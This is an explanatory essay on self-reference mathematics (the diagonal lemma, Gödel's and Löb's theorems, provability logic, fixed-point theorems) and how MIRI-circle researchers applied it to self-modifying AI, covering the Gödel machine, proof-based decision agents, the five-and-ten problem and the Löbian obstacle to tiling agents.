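# How fixed-point and self-reference mathematics became a research program in AI safety

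## Löb's theorem, diagonal sentences and fixed points: the mathematics needed

A fixed point of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged. Squaring has two, 0 and 1. Logicians also use the term for a sentence that is equivalent to a statement about itself. Between about 1910 and 1955, mathematicians worked out when fixed points must exist and what follows when they do. That work produced some of the best-known limits on mathematical proof, including Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931. Decades later, a small group of AI researchers took up the same tools. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why so many of the institute's papers cite a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

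### How arithmetic can describe proofs

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones, explicit enough that a machine could check each step. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its axioms describe zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, and they include induction, the principle that if zero has a property, and the next number has it whenever a number does, then every number has it. A proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. "PA proves P" means only that such a list exists with P as its last sentence. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Soundness is a stronger requirement, that everything the system proves is true.

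PA is on its face only about numbers, but Gödel noticed that its sentences are strings of symbols, and that strings can be numbered too. In the version of his scheme that the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* uses, the symbol 0 has code 1 and the equals sign has code 5, so "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. Using these entries as the exponents of successive primes turns the sequence into one number, 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Every number factors into primes in exactly one way, so the sentence can be recovered from 2430. A proof is a list of sentences, so applying the same method to their numbers gives the proof a number as well.

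Facts about symbols now correspond to facts about numbers. "This string is a variable" becomes a claim that some number is a particular sort of power of two. "The number n codes a proof of the sentence with code m" becomes a very long but ordinary relation between n and m. The language of PA can express this relation because a computer could check it, and the language can express any relation that a computer can check. The notation □P abbreviates "some number codes a proof of P". The sentence □P contains P's code number, not P itself, although the notation suggests otherwise.

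If PA proves P, then some number codes the proof. PA can verify this by calculation, so PA proves □P. But if P has no proof, a search through all the candidate proofs never ends, and there may be no finite calculation that shows that none exists. This asymmetry matters for everything below.

### Building a sentence about itself

English has the word "this", and PA has nothing like it. There is a way to get the same effect with quotation marks alone. Take the phrase "yields an unprovable sentence when put after its own quotation", and put it after its own quotation:

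> "Yields an unprovable sentence when put after its own quotation" yields an unprovable sentence when put after its own quotation.

The sentence states that applying a certain operation to a certain phrase produces an unprovable sentence. The result of that operation is the original sentence, so it is true exactly if it is unprovable. It refers to itself without using "this" or "I".

In arithmetic, code numbers do the job of quotation marks. Write ⌜D⌝ for the code number of a sentence D. The diagonal lemma states that for any property A(x) expressible in arithmetic there is a sentence D such that PA proves

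D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

The proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives in full, follows the English sentence closely:

1. Let sub(n) be the following operation. Take the formula whose code is n, which has a blank in it, write the number n into the blank, and return the code of the resulting sentence. This is clerical work, so PA can express it.
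2. Given the property A, form the formula B(x): "sub(x) has property A".
3. B(x) has a code number of its own. Call it k, and let D be the sentence B(k), which reads "sub(k) has property A".
4. By the definition in step 1, sub(k) is the code of the formula B with k in its blank. That sentence is D. So D is equivalent to "the code of D has property A", and PA can do the calculation that shows it.

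Such a sentence D is a fixed point of A. People usually describe it as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has the property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* cautions against taking this literally, since the lemma guarantees only that D and A(⌜D⌝) provably have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning. The description is harmless as long as one remembers that the proofs use only the equivalence. Gödel proved only the case he needed, and the general lemma seems to be due to Rudolf Carnap in 1934.

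### What no consistent system can prove or define

Apply the lemma to the property "is not provable". The result is a sentence G for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G.

If PA proved G, it would also prove □G, by the calculation described earlier. But G is equivalent to ¬□G, so PA would prove ¬□G as well and be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. If PA proved ¬G, it would prove □G, the claim that some number codes a proof of G, although no number does. A consistent system could prove a false claim of this kind, so this half of Gödel's argument needs a slightly stronger assumption, that PA proves no false claims of the form "there is a number such that…", where a calculation can check each candidate. J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that plain consistency is enough if G is replaced with a more complicated sentence. Either way, there is a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes.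 This is the first incompleteness theorem, and it holds for any consistent system with checkable axioms and a modest amount of arithmetic.

If PA is consistent, G is also true, because it is equivalent to the statement that G has no proof in PA, and it has none. A stronger system can prove G. For example, adding G to PA as a new axiom gives a system that proves G in one line, though that system has a new sentence it cannot prove.

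The second theorem builds on the first half of that argument, which is elementary reasoning about codes and calculations that PA can itself carry out. So PA proves "if PA is consistent, then G is not provable", and since G is equivalent to its own unprovability, PA proves "if PA is consistent, then G". If PA could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent PA cannot do. Hence no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency.

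Even if PA could prove its own consistency, the proof would not be evidence that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency. Other systems can prove that PA is consistent. Gerhard Gentzen gave such a proof in 1936, using a form of induction that goes beyond PA's. One can also add "PA is consistent" to PA as an axiom. The new system proves PA's consistency but not its own, so one adds another axiom, and so on without end. According to the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, Gödel said in a 1951 lecture that someone who sees that a set of axioms is correct also sees that they are consistent, and so knows a piece of mathematics that can't be proved from the axioms.

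Alfred Tarski's theorem shows that no formula in the language of PA defines arithmetical truth. Suppose there were a formula True(x) for which PA proved True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. The diagonal lemma, applied to ¬True(x), gives a sentence L, the liar, with L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝). But the supposed truth formula gives True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L, so True(⌜L⌝) would be equivalent to its own negation, a contradiction. Since arithmetic does have a formula for provability, truth and provability cannot coincide, and a sound system must leave some truth unproved. Gödel first reached incompleteness by this route in 1930. He later rebuilt the argument without the notion of truth, which some philosophers around him in Vienna regarded as suspect.

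### Löb's theorem

If PA is sound, then every sentence of the form □P → P ("if P is provable, then P") is true. Logicians call these sentences reflection principles. The second incompleteness theorem shows that PA can't prove all of them, even though each seems to express only minimal trust in PA's proofs. This raises the question of which ones PA can prove.

Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence H equivalent to its own *provability*, H ↔ □H, is provable. Intuition doesn't settle the question, because H would be true if provable and false if unprovable, and both cases seem consistent. Löb answered it three years later with a more general result, which he credited to an anonymous referee, who turned out to be Henkin.

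**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only if it also proves P, in which case the implication follows trivially. Henkin's sentence H is provable because PA proves □H → H by construction.

The proof uses three facts about □, called the provability conditions. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave a clumsier version of them in 1939, which Löb simplified.

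- **Condition 1.** If PA proves A, then PA proves □A. A proof is a number, and PA can check it.
- **Condition 2.** PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of A → B and a proof of A, put one after the other and add B as a last line.
- **Condition 3.** PA proves □A → □□A. This is condition 1 again, except that PA now proves it about itself. Checking it in detail takes about a dozen tedious pages.

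Löb's proof is based on an old fallacy, Curry's paradox, which *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* presents as a proof that Santa Claus exists. The paradox uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If we suppose the sentence is true, then what it states holds and its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that *if* the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is what the sentence states. So the sentence is true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof uses the same argument with "provable" in place of "true".

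Let P be "Santa Claus exists", and pretend that PA's language can express it. Assume that PA proves □P → P, that is, "if there is a proof that Santa Claus exists, then he exists". PA proves each line below.

1. S ↔ (□S → P). The diagonal lemma supplies this S, which amounts to "if S is provable, then Santa Claus exists".
2. □(S → (□S → P)). Condition 1, applied to the left-to-right half of line 1.
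3. □S → □(□S → P). Condition 2, applied to line 2.
4. □S → (□□S → □P). Condition 2 once more.
5. □S → □□S. Condition 3.
6. □S → □P. From lines 4 and 5: if S is provable, then so is "Santa Claus exists".
7. □P → P. The assumption.
8. □S → P. From lines 6 and 7: if S is provable, then Santa Claus exists.
9. S. Line 8 is the very statement to which S is equivalent.
10. □S. Condition 1, applied to line 9.
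11. P. From lines 8 and 10: Santa Claus exists.

Line 7 is the only line that uses the assumption □P → P, and it is where the proof differs from Curry's fallacious argument. Curry's argument uses truth, and the step from "P is true" to P is available for every P, so the argument proves everything and must contain an error. The corresponding step from "P is provable" to P has to be assumed, and Löb's theorem shows that a system can prove □P → P only if it proves P. A system that proved □P → P for every P would therefore prove every sentence, including contradictions.

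The second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let P be a contradiction such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. The statement that PA is consistent is then ¬□⊥, "no proof of a contradiction exists". In ordinary logic "not X" is equivalent to "X implies a contradiction", so ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, which has the form □P → P. If PA proves this, then by Löb's theorem it also proves ⊥, so a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. Tarski's theorem follows in much the same way. A truth formula would satisfy all three conditions and would also give True(⌜A⌝) → A for every A, so the system would prove every A.

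These results depend on which formula expresses "provable" in arithmetic. Rosser's formula counts a proof of a sentence only if no proof of its negation has a smaller code. For a consistent system, it picks out exactly the same sentences as the standard formula, but the system can prove its own "consistency" when the claim uses Rosser's formula. This loophole is not very useful, because Rosser's formula violates at least one of the three conditions, so one can't reason with it in the ordinary way, for example by chaining proofs together.

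### The logic of provability

The Löb proof never looked inside the sentences or at any numbers. It only moved boxes around. Logicians isolated the rules for doing this in a small system called GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas consist of letters such as p and q, the ordinary connectives, ⊥ and □. It has the laws of ordinary propositional logic, the rule that □A is a theorem whenever A is, condition 2, and one further axiom:

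□(□A → A) → □A.

This is Löb's theorem stated inside the system. Condition 3 then follows, so GL needs no separate axiom for it.

In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL is complete for this purpose: a formula is a theorem of GL exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing its letters with arithmetical sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* stresses that this is remarkable because an algorithm can decide what GL proves, but none can decide in general what PA proves. A computer can therefore settle any question about provability that can be stated in GL's restricted language.

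GL also has a fixed-point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975. If every occurrence of p in a formula A(p) lies inside some box, then there is a formula B that doesn't contain p, such that GL proves B ↔ A(B). Any two such formulas are provably equivalent, and there is an algorithm for finding one. So a sentence that refers to itself only through provability is always provably equivalent to one that doesn't refer to itself.

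| The sentence p is equivalent to | In words | What p comes to |
|---|---|---|
| ¬□p | "I am not provable" (Gödel) | ¬□⊥, "the system is consistent" |
| □p | "I am provable" (Henkin) | a plain truth, such as 0 = 0 |
| □¬p | "My negation is provable" | □⊥, "the system is inconsistent" |
| □p → q | "If I am provable, then q" (Löb) | □q → q |

In the last row, for example, substituting □q → q for p turns the right-hand side into □(□q → q) → q. By GL's special axiom, □(□q → q) implies □q, and the converse holds because a proof of q is also a proof of □q → q. The right-hand side is therefore equivalent to □q → q, the sentence we substituted for p. The liar, p ↔ ¬p, isn't in the table because the theorem doesn't apply when p is not inside a box.

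### Programs that use their own source code

In 1938 Stephen Kleene proved the recursion theorem, a counterpart to the diagonal lemma for computer programs. It states that for any computable function f(e, x), where e is a program's source code and x is an input, there is a program with source code e that outputs f(e, x) when run on x. A programmer can therefore always include the line "let e be my own source code" and have the program print e, measure its length, or compare it with another program's code, without reading a file.

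The construction resembles the one for sentences. Given the code a of a program with two inputs, a mechanical procedure can fix the first input at a itself and return the code s(a) of the resulting one-input program. Let d be the code of a two-input program that computes f(s(a), x) on inputs a and x. The program we want has code e = s(d). Running e on x means running d on d and x, which gives f(s(d), x) = f(e, x).

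The theorem applies to every computable f, even one that seems to force a contradiction. Let f(e, x) be "run program e on x and add 1 to its output". The theorem then gives a program that runs itself on x and adds 1 to the result. This program calls itself forever and never outputs anything, so no output has to equal itself plus one. Failure to halt prevents a contradiction here, much as undecidability does for Gödel's sentence.

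### Fixed points of continuous functions

The remaining theorems come from topology and concern fixed points in the first sense, inputs that a function maps to themselves. L. E. J. Brouwer proved around 1911 that every continuous function from a solid ball to itself has a fixed point, in any finite number of dimensions.

In one dimension, a drawing is enough to show that a continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. The drawing is a square whose sides run from 0 to 1, with a diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The function's graph is an unbroken curve from the left side of the square to the right side. The diagonal starts at the bottom of the square and ends at the top, so the curve must start on or above it and end on or below it. The curve therefore meets the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the output equals the input.

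A curve with a jump can pass from one side of the diagonal to the other without meeting it. Shizuo Kakutani's theorem of 1941 deals with many such cases by allowing the function to return a set of values. If a vertical line fills the gap at the jump, every value between the two ends counts as an output for that input, and the line crosses the diagonal. In general, the theorem covers functions that assign to each point of a closed, bounded, convex region a non-empty convex set of points in the same region, provided that when a sequence of inputs and their chosen outputs both converge, the limiting output belongs to the set assigned to the limiting input. It guarantees that some point belongs to the set assigned to it.

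The liar sentence connects fixed points to logic. This sentence, L, is equivalent to "L is not true". If v is the truth value of L, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the equivalence requires that v = 1 − v. The paradox arises because the function that takes v to 1 − v swaps the only two values available, so it has no fixed point.

When v can be any probability from 0 to 1, the graph of the same function is an unbroken line from the top left corner of the square to the bottom right, and it crosses the diagonal at v = ½. If L has probability ½, then "L is not true" also has probability ½, so the requirement is met. The same method works for several sentences that refer to each other. If A is equivalent to "B is true" and B to "A is not true", no assignment of true and false works, but giving both probability ½ does. Each further sentence adds a dimension, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees a consistent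 assignment for any finite collection as long as the required values depend continuously on the assigned ones.

That last condition can fail. Let M be equivalent to "M has probability less than ½". If M's probability is below ½, then M is true and ought to have probability 1. If it is ½ or more, M is false and ought to have probability 0. The graph runs along the top of the square, drops to the bottom at ½, and never touches the diagonal, so the paradox returns. Filling the gap with a vertical line, as Kakutani's theorem allows, makes ½ a fixed point. But then the question "is this probability less than ½?" has no definite answer exactly at the threshold, and any probability of answering "yes", from 0 to 1, has to be acceptable there.

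## 2000 to 2012: why people worried about self-improving AI turned to logic

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit that became MIRI, began work in 2000 outside any university. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder and main researcher, had no degree and was self-taught. The institute expected that AI systems would become good enough at programming to improve their own code, that each improved version would make further improvements, and that the process could end in something far more capable than any person. Its *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) explained, at nearly book length, how to give such a system goals that are good for people. It served as background for a set of guidelines recommending design features that the institute thought developers might soon need.

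### The argument that goals must survive every rewrite

The case for proof rested on the length of the chain of rewrites. As a list of premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. An AI that can program well will rewrite itself many times, and each version writes the next.
2. What the AI eventually does depends on the goals of its latest version.
3. A version with the wrong goals passes them on, and people may be unable to repair it, because by then it is more capable than they are.
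4. Small risks therefore add up. If each rewrite independently preserves the goals with probability 1 − ε, then n rewrites preserve them with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ.
5. Only mathematical proof can make ε small enough.

If ε is one in a thousand, the goals survive a thousand rewrites about 37% of the time and ten thousand rewrites about one time in 22,000.

The first four premises show at most that ε has to be tiny. Only premise 5 makes proof look necessary, and its main support is that testing is much weaker than a proof, which can cover every input to a piece of code at once. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in a million, an engineer needs about three million tests without a failure. The tests also have to resemble the situations the new version will face, which is hard to arrange for a program more capable than any before it.

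Around 2006 Yudkowsky pointed to computer chips as a precedent. Engineers were already proving chip designs correct by combining human intelligence with computer algorithms, because neither was sufficient alone. An AI with both abilities might invent large changes to its own code and check each step with extreme reliability. But Yudkowsky called this "one way" that an AI might keep its goals stable, which is a weaker claim than premise 5.

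I think premise 5 is also the easiest to doubt.

A proof about a program is a proof about a formal description of the program, its hardware and its goals, so it doesn't detect mistakes in that description. Premise 4 also treats the error rate as constant. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with every rewrite, the total risk never exceeds 2%, however long the chain. Limiting the risk this way wouldn't require proofs, but someone would still have to explain why each version should be so much better at checking than the last.

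### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a machine learning researcher at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, had already designed a program that meets premise 5 literally. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that can rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial.

The machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function. The utility function scores how well things go, for example by expected total reward over the machine's lifetime. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that the software can contain a description of itself.

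The searcher generates candidate replacement programs along with proofs, until it proves a "target theorem" of this form:

utility of switching to the new program now > utility of carrying on with the present one.

The machine then runs the new program, which may overwrite everything, including the searcher. Schmidhuber argues that the machine is not being greedy when it takes the first improvement instead of waiting for a better one, because carrying on with the old program would include continuing to search and adopting whatever turned up later. A proof that switching is better than carrying on is therefore also a proof that switching is better than waiting.

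The design addresses goal stability because the machine can replace its utility function only after proving that the replacement is better according to the current one. It therefore can't switch to a bogus function that promises huge rewards. Schmidhuber also considered what would stop later rewrites from being destructive. He answered that the machine must prove the first rewrite useful before making it, and that this proof must take into account all the later rewrites it makes possible.

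Finding the proofs can take a very long time. The initial searcher tries every possible proof-generating program and gives each a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If a program with share P would find the proof in f steps, the whole search takes on the order of f/P steps. For a program 100 bits long, 1/P is about 10³⁰. The machine may speed up its own searcher only after it has found a proof.

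The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the machine can't prove because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The axioms also need to be sound, since proving a false target theorem could lead to a harmful rewrite. Schmidhuber discussed Gödel's results, but as limits on which improvements the machine can find. It ignores any improvement whose value it can't prove, and he argued that humans are no better off.

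The harder case is a rewrite that keeps a proof searcher. To show that the new version will do well, the machine has to prove something about changes that the new searcher will make later, based on theorems not yet found. Löb's theorem rules out the natural argument, that whatever the searcher proves is true and so whatever it does will be good, because this argument uses □P → P for arbitrary P. Schmidhuber wrote that all meta-levels collapse into one, and gave simple examples of provable improvements, such as doubling the speed of a subroutine. He did not work through a proof for the harder case, which became the subject of MIRI's work on the Löbian obstacle.

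### Yudkowsky's posts on Löb's theorem

In August 2008 Yudkowsky published *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, a proof in drawings made with Marcello Herreshoff. Its only link to AI was a parenthetical remark that an inability to trust a proof system like one's own "may be an issue for self-modifying AIs".

The post ended with a puzzle that combines Löb's theorem with the deduction theorem, a standard rule of logic. Under this rule, if F can be proved by assuming H, then H → F can be proved without the assumption. Together, the two theorems seem to give (□C → C) → C for every C. But if C has no proof, □C → C is automatically true, so C would be true as well. Every unprovable sentence, including 2 = 1, would then be true.

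The error is to assume □C → C when Löb's theorem requires PA to *prove* it. Line 10 of the Löb proof above goes from S to □S, which is valid only if PA proves S without extra assumptions. If □P → P is only assumed, the derivation of S depends on that assumption, so the step fails.

Two days later, Yudkowsky's *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself* (2008) compared three systems. The first is PA. The second, PA+1, adds to PA the axiom that anything provable *in PA* is true. If PA is sound, so is PA+1, and it proves some truths that PA can't. The third, Self-PA, has the axiom that anything provable *in Self-PA* is true. It looks almost the same as PA+1, but by Löb's theorem it proves every statement.

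A commenter asked how a theory could have an axiom about itself, and another described a closely related construction. In it, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence Φ equivalent to "PA with Φ added is consistent". PA with Φ added then proves its own consistency, so that theory is inconsistent.

Yudkowsky compared Self-PA to a calculator that, when someone presses "2 + 3", answers the question "what do I output when someone presses 2 + 3?" Any answer, even 54, is correct, because giving the answer makes it correct. He concluded that a belief needs a specific argument within a specific framework, and that "I believe it" is not such an argument. He wanted this lesson mostly for ethics, the subject of the series the post belonged to. He was also unsure how far it applied to people, who use induction to justify induction. He had tried and failed to show that this was inconsistent, and suspected that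 it might be valid. The 2008 posts identified a possible problem for self-modifying AI, but they contained no formal model of such an AI.

### Agents that search for proofs about themselves

The first formal models in this circle came from a different question: what does "if it chose differently" mean for a deterministic program? To compare possible rewrites, the program has to work out what would happen if it chose each one, but it will only ever choose one of them.

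People discussed this on LessWrong, a blog that Yudkowsky started in 2009, and on a private mailing list for decision theory. One of their main test cases was Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from philosophy in which a reliable predictor offers a player two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Players who take only the second box leave richer, even though taking both seems sensible because the contents are already fixed. If the player is a program, the predictor may have run a copy of it, in which case the same code produces both the prediction and the choice.

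Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its computation everywhere that computation runs. Wei Dai, a programmer known for an early digital cash proposal, developed the idea into updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). UDT represents the world as a set of programs. For each possible output, the agent estimates how those programs would run, and it returns the output with the best expected result. The estimates come from a component called "mathematical intuition", but the theory didn't specify how it works. Vladimir Nesov, another contributor, added that these programs need not mention the agent explicitly, because the agent can infer which parts of the world depend on its decision.

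Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer at Google, put proof search in place of the mathematical intuition. Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) describes an agent that can read its own source code and the world's. Write A for the agent's action and U for the resulting utility. The agent looks for proofs, up to a fixed length, of sentences of the form

A = a → U = u,

and then returns the action with the largest u that it found. In Newcomb's problem, let action 1 be taking one box and action 2 taking both. Short proofs give A = 1 → U = 1,000,000 and A = 2 → U = 1,000, so the agent takes one box.

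Slepnev called the reason this works "very weird". In ordinary logic, an if-then sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false. The agent doesn't take both boxes, so "if A = 2, then U is a billion" is true. But if the agent found a proof of that sentence, it would take both boxes and receive $1,000, which would make the sentence false. The agent takes the action in whichever proved sentence gives the highest utility, making its "if" part true, so if the proof system is sound, that sentence can't overstate the utility.

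Commenters worked out that the agent can't use this argument itself to prove that it won't take both boxes, because the argument assumes that the agent's proof system is consistent. If the agent could prove this, it could also prove anything about what would happen if it took both. But nothing here prevents the system from proving that an action has too low a payoff when the agent then doesn't take that action.

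### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose the agent can take either $5 or $10. Informally, it could go wrong by reasoning, "If I take the $5, the $10 must be worth less, because I always take the larger amount. So I should take the $5."

For the version with proofs, let X be the sentence

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

The second half looks false, since taking $10 pays 10. Now suppose that X has a proof and the agent acts on it.

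1. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5.
2. So A = 5 and U = 5, and the first half of X is true.
3. A = 10 is false, so the second half is true as well.
4. This reasoning needs only the source code, so PA can carry it out, and PA proves □X → X.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

PA has made no mistake. X is true, but only because the agent takes the $5.

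The argument starts by assuming, without justification, that if X has a proof, the agent will act on it. The argument fails if the agent first finds a proof that taking $10 pays 10. A later LessWrong post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, raises this objection, saying that the argument confuses "X is provable" with "this particular search finds a proof of X".

Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) gives a special case in which □X → X is provable. A separate program looks only for a proof of a sentence like X and hands it to the agent, which acts on the proof if it is valid. As a result, the agent takes the lower payoff. Slepnev credited Benja Fallenstein, later a MIRI researcher, with first noticing that such proofs were a problem.

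This shows that an agent can check every proof correctly and still choose badly. It doesn't show that every proof-searching agent fails, and Slepnev noted that some earlier designs avoided the problem by construction. He also explained how the problem might arise by accident. If the $10 payoff comes after a long calculation, a non-spurious proof about the $10 has to include that calculation, but the spurious proof can leave it out. A search that starts with the actions likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first.

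Using probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. A commenter on the 2010 post described a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. If the agent assigns 99% probability to both "if I take action 1, I get 1" and "if I take action 2, I get 5", it takes action 2. Both sentences are then true, the first only because the agent didn't take action 1, so scoring the agent's probabilities for accuracy would not reveal the error.

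Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) sets out a fix that he and Nesov found. The agent has access to an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program ever stops, and so whether any given sentence has a proof. In a step Slepnev called "playing chicken with the universe", the agent first checks whether PA proves that the agent won't take some action, and if so, takes that action at once.

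In the five-and-ten problem, suppose PA proved that taking the $10 pays 0. PA can also prove from the code that taking the $10 pays 10, so it would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10. The rule would then make the agent take it, and PA would have proved a falsehood. If PA is sound, it therefore has no proof that taking the $10 pays 0, and the agent takes the $10. The rule is never triggered when the system is sound, but it prevents the system from ruling out any action.

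No real computer can contain such a device. The fix also requires every action to have a provable payoff, which is often not the case in games between different programs. Slepnev's separate result on cooperation between programs led to its own line of research.

The Gödel machine avoids the five-and-ten problem more simply. Its target theorem compares the machine's state with one particular bit set to 1 and with that bit set to 0, whatever value the bit will actually have. This is enough to choose between $5 and $10. In Newcomb's problem, however, changing the machine's own bit doesn't change the predictor's copy, so a machine that reasoned this way would take both boxes.

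Researchers kept returning to the problem. Benson-Tilsen (2014) analysed how proof-searching agents behave when they know too much about themselves. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) described the same phenomenon in agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. One attempted fix for these agents is to have them try every action occasionally, so that they have some evidence about each.

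### Why logic, when machine learning was available

Schmidhuber worked in machine learning and still built his design around proofs, so people outside the field weren't the only ones to choose this approach. Anyone who accepted premise 5 would have considered good performance on test data too weak a guarantee.

The decision theorists also had a more specific reason for turning to logic. A learning agent can find out what an action leads to by trying it, and they discussed agents that sometimes act at random. The objection was that several copies of an agent would have to randomise together for this to work as intended, which is unrealistic in many games. One participant in the discussion of the 2011 post said the group was "not yet trying to make a good optimizer" and first wanted a mathematical definition of optimisation.

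Yudkowsky's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) uses an analogy to chess to defend working out the theory before building practical systems. Someone who couldn't describe a perfect chess program even with unlimited computing power would have little hope of writing a chess program for a real computer. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody could be certain self-modifying AI was similar. The analogy is strongest where the practical program approximates the ideal one, as chess programs do when they search part of the tree of possible games. It was much less clear what practical AI system would approximate a search through proofs.

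Logic also suited people with other jobs, because a result could fit in a blog post and strangers could check it. Slepnev, who became an unpaid research associate of the Singularity Institute in December 2011, could not do the work during his hours at Google. One reader of his 2011 post noticed that a step showed the proof system to be unsound, where Slepnev had written "inconsistent", and Slepnev corrected it. Another urged him to polish the result for a mainstream journal. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015), by the MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein, later brought decision theory by proof search to an academic audience.

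## 2012 to 2013: the Löbian obstacle to trusting a successor

In June 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff released *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a draft of about 20,000 words. In it they studied a simplified version of the case Schmidhuber had left open, where a rewrite keeps a proof searcher. According to the LessWrong post that announced the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, they had refined the results at two MIRI workshops, one in November 2012 with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano and another in April 2013.

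An agent design "tiles" if agents with that design approve building more agents with the same design and goal, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward attempt to write down such a design fails because of Löb's theorem.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

The agents in the paper have two parts, a suggester and a verifier. The suggester can propose actions by any method, including guesswork. The verifier accepts an action only if it has a proof that the action achieves the goal. A poor suggester wastes time, but it can't make the verifier accept a harmful action, so any guarantee about the agent depends on the verifier alone.

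To state the rule exactly, let T be a formal system that includes PA and can describe the agent's surroundings. Let G be the statement that the agent achieves its goal, for example that no reactor ever overheats. Write a for the sentence "the agent performs action a", and □P for "T proves P". The agent performs a only if it has found a proof in T of

a → G.

Anyone who believes that T is sound can conclude that this agent is safe, because it acts only when T proves that the action achieves G, and what T proves is true. This argument doesn't require a list of the actions the agent will take. That matters if the agent is more capable than the people examining it, because they couldn't predict everything it will do, just as people can't predict every move of a stronger chess player without being as strong themselves.

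Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents to be able to reason about their successors in the same way. Their Vingean principle, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, requires a design to work even when the parent can't predict what its successor will do.

### The step that the parent can't take

Suppose the agent can build a successor with the same rule, the same system T and the same goal G. Building the successor is an action, so the agent needs a proof in T that doing so leads to G. For any action b open to the successor, let b also stand for the sentence "the successor performs action b".

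1. The parent has the successor's source code, which shows that the successor performs b only after finding a proof of b → G. So T proves b → □(b → G).
2. The parent needs b → G itself. Since it doesn't know which action the successor will choose, it needs this for every b.
3. Line 1 gives only that b → G is *provable* if the successor performs b. To conclude that b → G is *true*, the parent needs □(b → G) → (b → G).
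4. If T proved this for every b, the parent could combine it with line 1, obtain b → G for every b, and approve the successor.
5. But the sentence in line 3 has the form □P → P. By Löb's theorem, T proves it only if T already proves b → G.

So the parent gains nothing from knowing that the successor checks its actions. It has to prove for itself that each action the successor might take achieves G, which removes most of the reasons for building a more capable successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

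The agent cannot use the two-step argument that satisfied its designers, so the obstacle blocks even trivial changes, such as replacing the agent with a copy that runs twice as fast. The obstacle also arises if the agent builds nothing, because its future self is another agent with the same rule.

An agent with this problem doesn't accept harmful successors, but it also turns down safe ones, so it can't improve itself much. The obvious fix, an axiom stating that whatever the agent's own system proves is true, would make things worse. The system would become inconsistent, like Yudkowsky's Self-PA, and the agent could then prove that any action achieves G.

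### Weaker axioms for each generation

A parent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be PA, and let T₁ be Yudkowsky's PA+1, which adds to PA every sentence of the form "if PA proves P, then P". T₂ adds the corresponding sentences about T₁, and so on. If PA is sound, all of these systems are sound.

Suppose the parent uses T₃ and the successor uses T₂. The sentence needed in line 3 is now "if T₂ proves b → G, then b → G", which is an axiom of T₃. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the sentence is about proofs in T₂, not proofs in T₃.

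The successor can approve an agent that uses T₁, and that agent can approve one that uses T₀, where the chain stops. Starting at a subscript of one billion allows a billion generations, but each approval uses one up, and an agent that has to approve its own future self uses them up just by continuing to run.

Infinite subscripts don't help either. An agent using a system T_ω that contains every Tₙ could approve a successor with any finite subscript, but only finitely many generations could follow that successor. Longer sequences of systems have the same defect, because the subscripts are ordinals, and every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

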